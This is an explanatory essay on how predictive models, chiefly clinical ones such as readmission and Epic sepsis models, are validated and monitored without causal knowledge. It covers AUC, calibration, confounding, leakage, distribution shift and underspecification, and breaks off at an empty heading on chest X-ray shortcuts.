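# Validating and Monitoring Predictive Models Without Causal Understanding

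## What does it mean to predict a system without understanding its causes?

A predictive model is a rule, learned from data, that turns inputs into an estimate of an unknown outcome. Banks use such models to judge whether a borrower will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to judge which patients are likely to deteriorate. The rule may be a short formula or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers can build it without knowing why the outcome happens, as long as they have past cases that record both the inputs and the outcome. To decide whether to trust the rule, they test it before release and monitor it afterwards. Statisticians have long asked how far this testing and monitoring can replace knowledge of causes, and the question has practical importance wherever people act on the estimates.

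Hospitals provide an example of this practice. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of US hospitals and found that 71% used predictive models within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. One typical use is to estimate the risk that a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge.

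### A readmission model and how to score it

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, on the day of discharge, how likely each patient is to return within 90 days. The inputs are information already in the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, test results and earlier admissions. The label is the recorded true outcome for a case, here whether the patient returned within 90 days. In training, an algorithm adjusts the rule that turns inputs into estimates until those estimates fit the labels of past patients as well as possible.

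A flexible enough rule can fit past patients almost perfectly by absorbing their accidental quirks, so its score on those patients means little. Developers therefore keep some labelled cases, called held-out data, out of training and use them only to score the finished model. The statistician Leo Breiman used held-out data as a consultant in the 1970s, on a project to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels twelve hours ahead. Breiman (2001) recounts in *Statistical Modeling* that the team had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables, trained on the first five years and tested on the last two. The final model raised too many false alarms, and the project failed. In a second project, to detect chlorine in chemical compounds, Breiman trained on 25,000 compounds, tested on another 5,000 and reached 95% accuracy.

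For a model that outputs probabilities, "accuracy" covers at least two separate qualities. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. Its usual measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which equals the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher score than a random case without it. Take four patients. The model gives Ana a 60% risk of returning, Carla 40%, Ben 30% and Dev 10%. Ana and Ben return; Carla and Dev do not. There are four ways to pair a patient who returned with one who stayed home:

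- Ana (60%) and Carla (40%): right order
- Ana (60%) and Dev (10%): right order
- Ben (30%) and Carla (40%): wrong order
- Ben (30%) and Dev (10%): right order

Three pairs out of four are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every pair correctly.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The simplest check compares the average prediction, (60 + 40 + 30 + 10) / 4 = 35%, with the observed rate of 50%. This model's estimates look too low, but four patients are far too few to tell a fault from chance. A stricter check is whether about 20 in every 100 patients with estimates near 20% return.

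A model can rank patients well but estimate their probabilities badly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk seem not to need advanced surgery, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change. The paper adds that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, since the AUC doesn't reflect how serious each kind of mistake is.

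Models that predict hospital readmission rank patients only moderately well. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* (2026) reported an AUC of 0.645 for its best model of readmission, compared with about 0.82 for its best models of death. Earlier reviews found AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70 for readmission, regardless of the algorithm. *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions* (2025), a review, reported a somewhat higher pooled AUC of 0.73 for patients with chronic lung disease. Hospitals never record much of what sends people back, so a better algorithm cannot recover that information.

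All these scores describe the patients in the test. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use, such as a new hospital, an older population or a changed discharge policy. External validation tests the model on data from another place, period or population to look for the effects of such shifts. *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* (2026) reports that one readmission model for people with type 2 diabetes had an AUC of 0.744 on the training patients, 0.702 on a validation set and 0.589 on patients from a different period. The last figure has an uncertainty interval of 0.378 to 0.803, so the drop may be real or just noise.

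### Seeing and setting

A barometer's needle falls before rain, so anyone who reads it can forecast rain. Pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, because low air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the rain, and moving the needle does not change the pressure.

A forecaster estimates P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases in which X is observed. Statisticians write the probability of Y if someone sets X as P(Y | do(X)). Setting or changing a variable, as opposed to observing its value, is called an intervention. On a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, the philosopher Weinberger says, the "do" operation breaks all the arrows going into the chosen variable and leaves every other arrow alone. Moving a barometer's needle by hand therefore breaks the arrow from air pressure to the needle but not the one from air pressure to rain.

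A causal model describes which variables influence which, so that its user can work out the effect of changing one of them. Similarly, Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count a model as causal when it distinguishes interventions from observations. A predictive model doesn't need to make this distinction.

The two probabilities can point in opposite directions. Imagine that the hospital has been sending nurses to visit some patients at home, mostly frail ones, and that the records of 1,000 patients look like this (the figures are invented):

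| Patients | Visited | Of these, returned | Not visited | Of these, returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail (200) | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Robust (800) | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 240 | 68 (28%) | 760 | 92 (12%) |

Patients with a visit on record returned more than twice as often as the rest. A predictive model that included visits but not frailty would correctly associate a visit with higher risk, since P(return | visit) is 28%. Within each frailty group, however, visited patients returned less often. If frailty is the only thing that influences both who gets a visit and who returns, we can calculate the return rate under a policy by weighting each group's rate by its share of all patients. Visiting everyone gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%, and visiting no one gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, so visits reduce returns despite being associated with more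 of them.

Frailty is a confounder here, a common cause that creates or distorts an association. More records of the same kind would only make the estimates of 28% and 12% more precise. Lange and Kording point out that overcoming confounding requires either expert knowledge of which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions. In *Everything Is Prediction*, Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026) argue that modern machine learning is fundamentally the estimation of predictive distributions, but they also accept that held-out accuracy, however high, does not turn P(Y | X) into P(Y | do(X)).

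Adjusting for every available variable is not safe either. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives the example of estimating the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, so an automatic procedure would probably adjust for it. But smoking lowers birthweight. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others, so an analyst who adjusted for birthweight could conclude that smoking protects them. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone that birthweight should be left out, and needs to know how it is causally related to smoking and infant death.

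Randomisation avoids much of this problem. If the hospital assigned the visits at random, the groups with and without visits would have similar proportions of frail and robust patients, and the difference in their return rates would estimate the average effect of the visits. The hospital would then know that visits work without knowing why. "Understanding causes" can therefore mean knowing what an intervention does or knowing how it does it, and a purely predictive model provides neither kind of knowledge.

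### Prediction as a goal in its own right

In a 2001 essay, Breiman attacked statisticians' long habit of treating prediction as a by-product of explanation. He described nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes, and divided statisticians into two cultures by how they treat what is inside. Those in the data-modelling culture assume a particular process, such as a linear equation plus random noise, then estimate its parameters from data and check the fit. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well and judge it by its accuracy on test cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data-modelling culture.

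Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from an assumed process describe that process, and describe nature only if the assumption is right. The standard tests of that assumption were also weak. In a simulation with seven input variables, they failed to reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. Test-set accuracy at least compares the model's predictions with observed outcomes.

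In a reply printed with the essay, the statistician D. R. Cox accepted that a purely empirical method may be best where new situations closely resemble the data, as in short-term economic forecasting or real-time flood forecasting. Cox named the stability of the predictor and the need for occasional recalibration as the key issues there. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions, and Cox thought these become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process. One of Cox's examples was the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. That would be an intervention, so no test set drawn from existing practice contains the answer.

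Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, showed that the two goals call for different models even when the data are the same. Explanatory modelling, in Shmueli's definition, uses statistical models to test causal hypotheses; predictive modelling uses them to predict new observations. The mathematical reason lies in how prediction error breaks down. For a new case, the expected squared error is

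Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂),

where f̂ is the fitted model. Var(Y) is the scatter that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from having the wrong form of model. Var(f̂) is the error from having estimated the model on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove bias, because a biased model misdescribes the process. Someone who wants to predict cares only about the total, and will accept some bias in return for a larger cut in variance. A model that leaves out a real cause can therefore predict better than the correct one, if the data are too few to estimate that cause's effect well.

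Breiman also held that better predictive accuracy brings more reliable information about the mechanism. Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, tested a version of that idea on simulated data, where they knew the true process. They fitted about 1.7 million models to 28,800 datasets. They could safely use predictive accuracy to choose the model that best recovered the true effect only if the candidate models already matched the true causal structure well enough. An analyst who doesn't know that structure therefore cannot count on predictive accuracy to reveal it.

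### Umbrellas and rain dances

None of this would matter to a hospital that never needed causes. The economists Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argued that many decisions are of that sort. One policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether dances cause rain. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, and needs only the chance of rain. Let Y be the outcome, X₀ the action and π the payoff. The value of a little more of the action is

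dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the action's value given the outcome Y, so evaluating it requires a prediction of Y. The second is the value the action adds by changing Y, which requires causal knowledge to evaluate. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain, so its second term is zero. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because the dance has value only through the rain it brings.

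Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year goes through the operation for little benefit. They trained a model on 65,395 operations, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving this group's operations to eligible patients at lower risk averted 10,512 futile procedures a year but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

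The surgery example needs more causal knowledge than the umbrella comparison suggests. The economists took the benefits of surgery as established, and they left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. They could treat the rest as pure prediction because earlier medical work had answered the causal question. A study of prediction in schools, *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* (2023), objects that their framework passes over the step from a prediction to an intervention. That step matters for the readmission model. A hospital that uses the estimates to decide how many beds to keep free needs only the prediction, as with the umbrella. If it uses them to decide which patients a nurse should visit, it also needs to know whether visits reduce readmissions, and for which patients. *From algorithms to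 action* (2024) points out that even the estimates depend on clinicians continuing to make treatment decisions as they did before.

### What can stand in for understanding

Hernán and colleagues divide data science into three tasks, which they illustrate with stroke. Description summarises the data, for instance by grouping women who have had a stroke according to their symptoms. Prediction maps inputs to outputs, such as a woman's characteristics to her chance of having a stroke next year. Counterfactual prediction estimates what would happen if the world were different, such as whether starting a statin would lower that chance.

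Prediction is much easier to automate than answering causal questions. Once experts have chosen the inputs and the outcome, prediction requires a large dataset, an algorithm and a measure of performance, and the algorithm can improve the mapping from inputs to outcome without further expert help. Causal questions also require knowledge of how the variables influence one another, which usually means making assumptions that nobody can verify from the data. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate made from observational data. They make an exception for systems with known rules, such as the board game Go, where a program can work out the result of any move.

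A hospital that doesn't know why its patients return can still wait 90 days and count how many did. Checking predictions against outcomes in this way can therefore substitute for understanding the causes. The hospital can test the model on patients the algorithm has never seen, track its performance once it is in use, and stop or repair it if that performance falls. In a survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% of hospitals with predictive models had checked at least some of them for accuracy. After introducing their models, 79% had evaluated or monitored some of them, but only 58% had done so for all or most.

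## What does a good score on held-out data establish?

A score on held-out data estimates how well a model will do on future cases. Statisticians can prove that the estimate is sound without knowing anything about causes, but the proof assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases.

Suppose each case is a random draw from a distribution P of inputs X and outcomes Y. The loss L measures how bad a single prediction is. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A hospital would like to know the average loss of its model f over all the cases that P could produce,

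R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)].

It cannot calculate this, because it doesn't know P. It can calculate the average loss on n held-out cases,

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

If the held-out cases are random draws from P and played no part in building f, this average is an unbiased estimate of R(f), meaning that it may be too high or too low in any one sample but is right on average across samples. The argument doesn't depend on f's internal structure, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a short formula.

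If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 held-out cases correctly, its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 1.9 points. Four times as many test cases would halve that margin.

The margin of error is wider for rare outcomes. If 33 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and the model caught 20 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 61%, plus or minus about 17 percentage points. A rule that predicted no sepsis for every patient would be 96.7% accurate but would catch none of the cases.

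The margin allows only for chance in which cases landed in the test set, not for a change in P. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) say in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that the assumption of a single distribution cannot hold in practice, because hospitals differ and each one changes over time. The score is also an average, so the 100 errors could all fall on one kind of patient. Two models with the same score can also behave differently on other data, a problem called underspecification.

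### Harder tests

Developers can find out how much such differences matter by choosing test cases that are less like the training cases.

The easiest test is a random split of past cases into training and test sets. It checks for overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training cases. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed that these quirks can make training scores misleading. They repeatedly built a model to predict death after injury from four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. With small samples, the AUC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, although a model built on all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815.

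Even so, Collins and colleagues generally advise against random splits. Splitting a small dataset leaves both parts too small, and a model developed on a very large one shows little overfitting to detect. They prefer methods that train the final model on every case. In cross-validation, for example, developers divide the data into, say, ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. The average score estimates the performance of a model trained on all ten.

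A split by time trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones, as Breiman did with the ozone data. This tests whether patterns from one period persist into the next. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its estimates with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average estimate was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the estimate had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone who checked only how well the model ranked patients by risk would have missed the growing overestimate.

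In a split by site, developers hold out a whole hospital, train on the others, and repeat this for each hospital. This tests whether the hospitals are interchangeable. The test matters because a model can rely on clues about how a hospital handles its patients, as one that detected hip fractures in X-rays apparently did. It had an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex, pain and other patient characteristics, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the cases on factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order. A random split leaves those clues in place because the same scanners supply both the training and test data. Holding out a hospital removes at least the clues specific to it.

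External validation goes further by testing whether a model's performance carries over to a different population and, often, to data that other people collected with different equipment. One study tested 104 models of cardiovascular disease and found that their median AUC was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on new data. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike and so harder to rank. A lower AUC in a new population therefore doesn't always mean that the model has the wrong relationships between predictors and outcome.

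All these tests can use archived records. In silent running, the hospital connects the model to its live systems and stores the predictions without showing them to anyone. This tests whether the model receives the same information in live use as it did from the archive. For example, a blood result that the archive dates to 8 a.m. may not have reached the computer until noon. Because no clinician sees the predictions, they cannot influence treatment, which could change the outcomes used to score them.

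### Leakage, reuse and bad labels

A held-out score can be wrong even for the population the data came from. The best-documented cause is leakage, in which a flaw in collecting, sampling or preparing the data creates a link between inputs and outcome that will not exist in real use. The model relies on that link, so its held-out score is too high.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews, from 17 scientific fields, that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In law, one review found errors in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. These counts don't give the overall rate of leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had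 reported problems. They regard their totals as a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

They distinguish eight types of leakage. Four arise when researchers fail to keep the training and test data apart:

- They have no test set at all.
- They prepare both sets together, for example by copying rare cases to balance the data before splitting it, so that copies of one case land on both sides.
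- They use the whole dataset to choose which inputs to include.
- They overlook duplicate records that appear in both sets.

The fifth type is an input that the model should not have. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. No statistical check can settle whether an input is legitimate. Someone has to know what the variable means and when it becomes available, so this part of validation requires some understanding of the system.

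In the other three types, the test cases don't represent the cases the claim is about. Researchers may test a forecasting model on events that happened before those in its training data. They may put tissue samples from the same patient in both the training and test sets, then claim that the model works for new patients. Or they may select a biased sample of test cases, as in a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

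Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex machine-learning models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four papers that made this comparison contained leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

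Repeated use of a test set causes a less obvious error. Suppose a team builds 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average, by luck. The effect is smaller for real models because they tend to share errors, but a team that reports only the top score will still overstate that model's accuracy. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers who split data randomly may be tempted to take "multiple looks" until a result satisfies them. The usual remedy is to choose a model using one portion of the data, then score it on another portion kept unused until then.

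The label may also be wrong. When seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. If 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right only 86% of the time. Systematic errors, by contrast, can make a model look better than it is if it learns the habits of the people who record the labels. That seems to have happened with a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals.

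### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems to build a model that warns of sepsis. The model updates each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

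In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model. According to Healthcare Innovation, it covered nearly 28,000 patients with more than 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The team counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis later in the stay, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight such patients to find one case.

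In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh thought the two teams had defined the onset of sepsis differently and that Epic's definition was not the clinically meaningful one, but did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

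Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered. They analysed 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and calculated the AUC three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
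| Only those before clinicians began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

The model looked excellent when it could use evidence that clinicians already suspected sepsis, but without that evidence it ranked patients no better than chance. Some of the last drop in performance may reflect the smaller amount of data available early in a stay. But the model had no detectable skill before anyone suspected sepsis, which is when a warning is most useful.

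*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Two other Epic models came closer to their reported AUCs. The readmission model averaged 0.70 against a reported 0.73, and the general deterioration model averaged 0.79 against 0.80.

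In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. The old version ran silently alongside it and scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. The new version did better at every site, so easier patients or a more convenient definition of sepsis cannot fully explain the improvement.

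The model still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another hospital's threshold. Wong and colleagues also had to leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

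In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version in silent mode at three hospitals near Boston, without local tuning. The usual scoring method takes one score per hospital stay, which is the highest from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. But the method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis, and clinicians don't know in advance which eight hours to look at. So the team also tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

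When Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions, the AUC dropped less, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Local tuning and the details of the scoring may each explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a model has no single AUC until someone specifies the patients, the label and the moment of prediction.

The labels are also imperfect. Both 2026 studies used versions of the current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, which counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. Cases that nobody recognised or treated therefore don't count as misses. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model can therefore predict the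 label several hours ahead and still be no earlier than a good doctor.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Why no model is ever simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that this kind of variation is normal, and that researchers should stop calling any prediction model "validated". Their reasons are that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

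Patients can differ a great deal between hospitals, even hospitals of the same type. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the others. A model of death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had an average AUC of 0.77, but its AUC in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration was even less predictable. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

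Better measurements can make a model's predictions worse. A model trained on hurried, noisy blood-pressure readings learns how much weight to give readings of that quality. If another hospital measures more carefully, the same number carries different information, and the learned weight is no longer right.

Van Calster and colleagues consider a model that has performed well on recent data in tens of varied locations, with little difference in performance between them. They call this an important and reassuring finding, but it cannot guarantee good performance in the next location or show how patients will change. A hospital still has much better grounds for trusting that model than one with a single good result, and it can use the spread of past results to get an idea of how wrong the model might be locally.

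They therefore want researchers to spend less effort on new models and more on testing promising ones in many places. Developers should build models on data from several sites, standardise how staff measure the inputs, report the variation between sites as well as the average, and publish the model so that others can test it. A hospital should validate a model locally before adopting it, then monitor it and update it when its calibration worsens. A common rule of thumb for external tests is to include at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome.

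Van Calster and colleagues also question why some journals demand "an external validation" in every paper that introduces a model. That rule may tempt researchers to report a single outside test that came out well. They reject the common practice of declaring a model validated because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, a cut-off they think has no scientific basis.

Readers can judge the quality of a test with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which updates a 2019 tool for appraising studies of prediction models in healthcare. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The evaluation questions help readers judge the risk of bias, meaning systematic error in the estimate of the model's performance. Readers separately judge applicability, which is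 whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. Even a flawless test at a teaching hospital may reveal little about how the model would perform at a rural clinic. A companion guideline, TRIPOD+AI, sets out what researchers should report, and *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely they do so.

Patel and colleagues applied the 2019 version of the tool to the three studies of Epic's original sepsis model and found no significant risk of bias in any of them. The spread from 0.54 to 0.72 therefore probably reflects real differences between hospitals more than careless testing.

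## How can models with equal scores differ, and how are their blind spots found?

A good held-out score can hide underspecification and failures on particular kinds of patient. Developers who don't know what causes the outcome have to test for these problems.

### Many models fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with nearly equal held-out scores. Let F* be the set of models the procedure could return whose average loss R(f) on the training distribution P is close to the lowest possible. Held-out scores cannot distinguish between models in F*, so arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the developer gets. On a different distribution, such as patients at another hospital, some of these models may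 do well and others badly, because neither training nor testing constrained how they handle inputs that P rarely produces.

This can happen even when the modeller knows the mechanism. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D,

where S is the number of people still susceptible, N is the whole population, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Suppose one modeller estimates β = 0.5 and D = 4, and another estimates β = 0.35 and D = 10. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.25 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But an epidemic with four-day infections peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and one with ten-day infections peaks at about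 36%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. More early case counts would not settle which pair is right, but a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious could.

Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which a model must use a misleading feature to get the best held-out score. One skin-cancer model relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that didn't use the ink would score worse. All the best-scoring models share this fault and could fail on patients whose skin hasn't been marked. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, could have returned an equally accurate model without the fault. Retraining helps tell the two apart, because structural failures recur in every retrained model,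 while failures due to underspecification are worse in some than in others.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues used retraining to show how common underspecification was. They ran training procedures of the kind used in real products many times each, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines random details such as the model's initial weights. They compared the models' held-out scores with their results on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular weakness. In the table, SD is the standard deviation across the retrained models, in percentage points.

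| Task | Models | Held-out accuracy | Stress test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photo | 50 | 75.9% (SD 0.1) | Heavily pixelated photos | 19.7% correct (SD 2.4) |
| The same task with a larger model | 30 | 86.2% (SD 0.1) | Photos with distorted contrast | 46.2% correct (SD 1.9) |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation of the model's choices with the share of women in each occupation | 0.26 to 0.51 |

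Pixelation makes the photo task much harder for every model, which is an ordinary effect of distribution shift. The wider spread in the models' scores, more than 20 times as wide on pixelated photos as on normal ones, is the sign of underspecification. A developer could not have avoided the worst models by choosing the one with the best held-out score, because held-out scores had little or no correlation with stress-test results.

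Ten medical models that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in AUC on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had almost identical calibration on the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on the new one.

Another experiment used the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The team trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three designs, and their held-out scores lay between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100. The team then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that aren't needed to diagnose kidney injury. Scores fell and spread out, so the models had been relying partly on when and how staff ordered tests. After these changes, two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions, but mostly for different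 patients or at different times. A model trained without time stamps scored just as well on held-out data, so the models hadn't needed to rely on time of day.

These experiments can only underestimate the problem, because changing the seed reaches a small part of F*. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched F* deliberately. They trained several models at once and penalised any two whose outputs responded to the same features of an image. Each image combined pictures of a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures matched the label, so a model could learn the task from any of them. In each of four test sets, only one picture still matched. A model trained in the usual way scored 99.8% when that picture was the handwritten digit and about 50%, no better than chance, on the other three test sets. Of eight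 models trained with the penalty and then fine-tuned, one reached 91% on the house numbers and another reached 81% on the garments.

Teney and colleagues also applied the method to images of tissue that might contain tumours. On images from new hospitals, the usual training gave 68% accuracy, and the best model from their method averaged 82.5%. But they picked that model by its results on the new hospitals' images, and accuracy on the original hospitals' images would not have identified it. They conclude that using held-out accuracy to choose a model for different data requires further assumptions.

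More recent systems have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different random seeds. The models' error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The model with the lowest held-out error had the highest error on Common Voice. Training on more data from more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

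The seed also makes it harder to show that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, assumed that retraining changes a medical-imaging model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference in accuracy between two methods then has a standard deviation of at least √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, however large the test set. If one method leads by less than about 2.3 points, there is more than a 5% chance that the other is actually better. In their simulations, the lead had to exceed 3 points. They based their assumption on datasets of a few hundred cases and expect less variation on larger ones.

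### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

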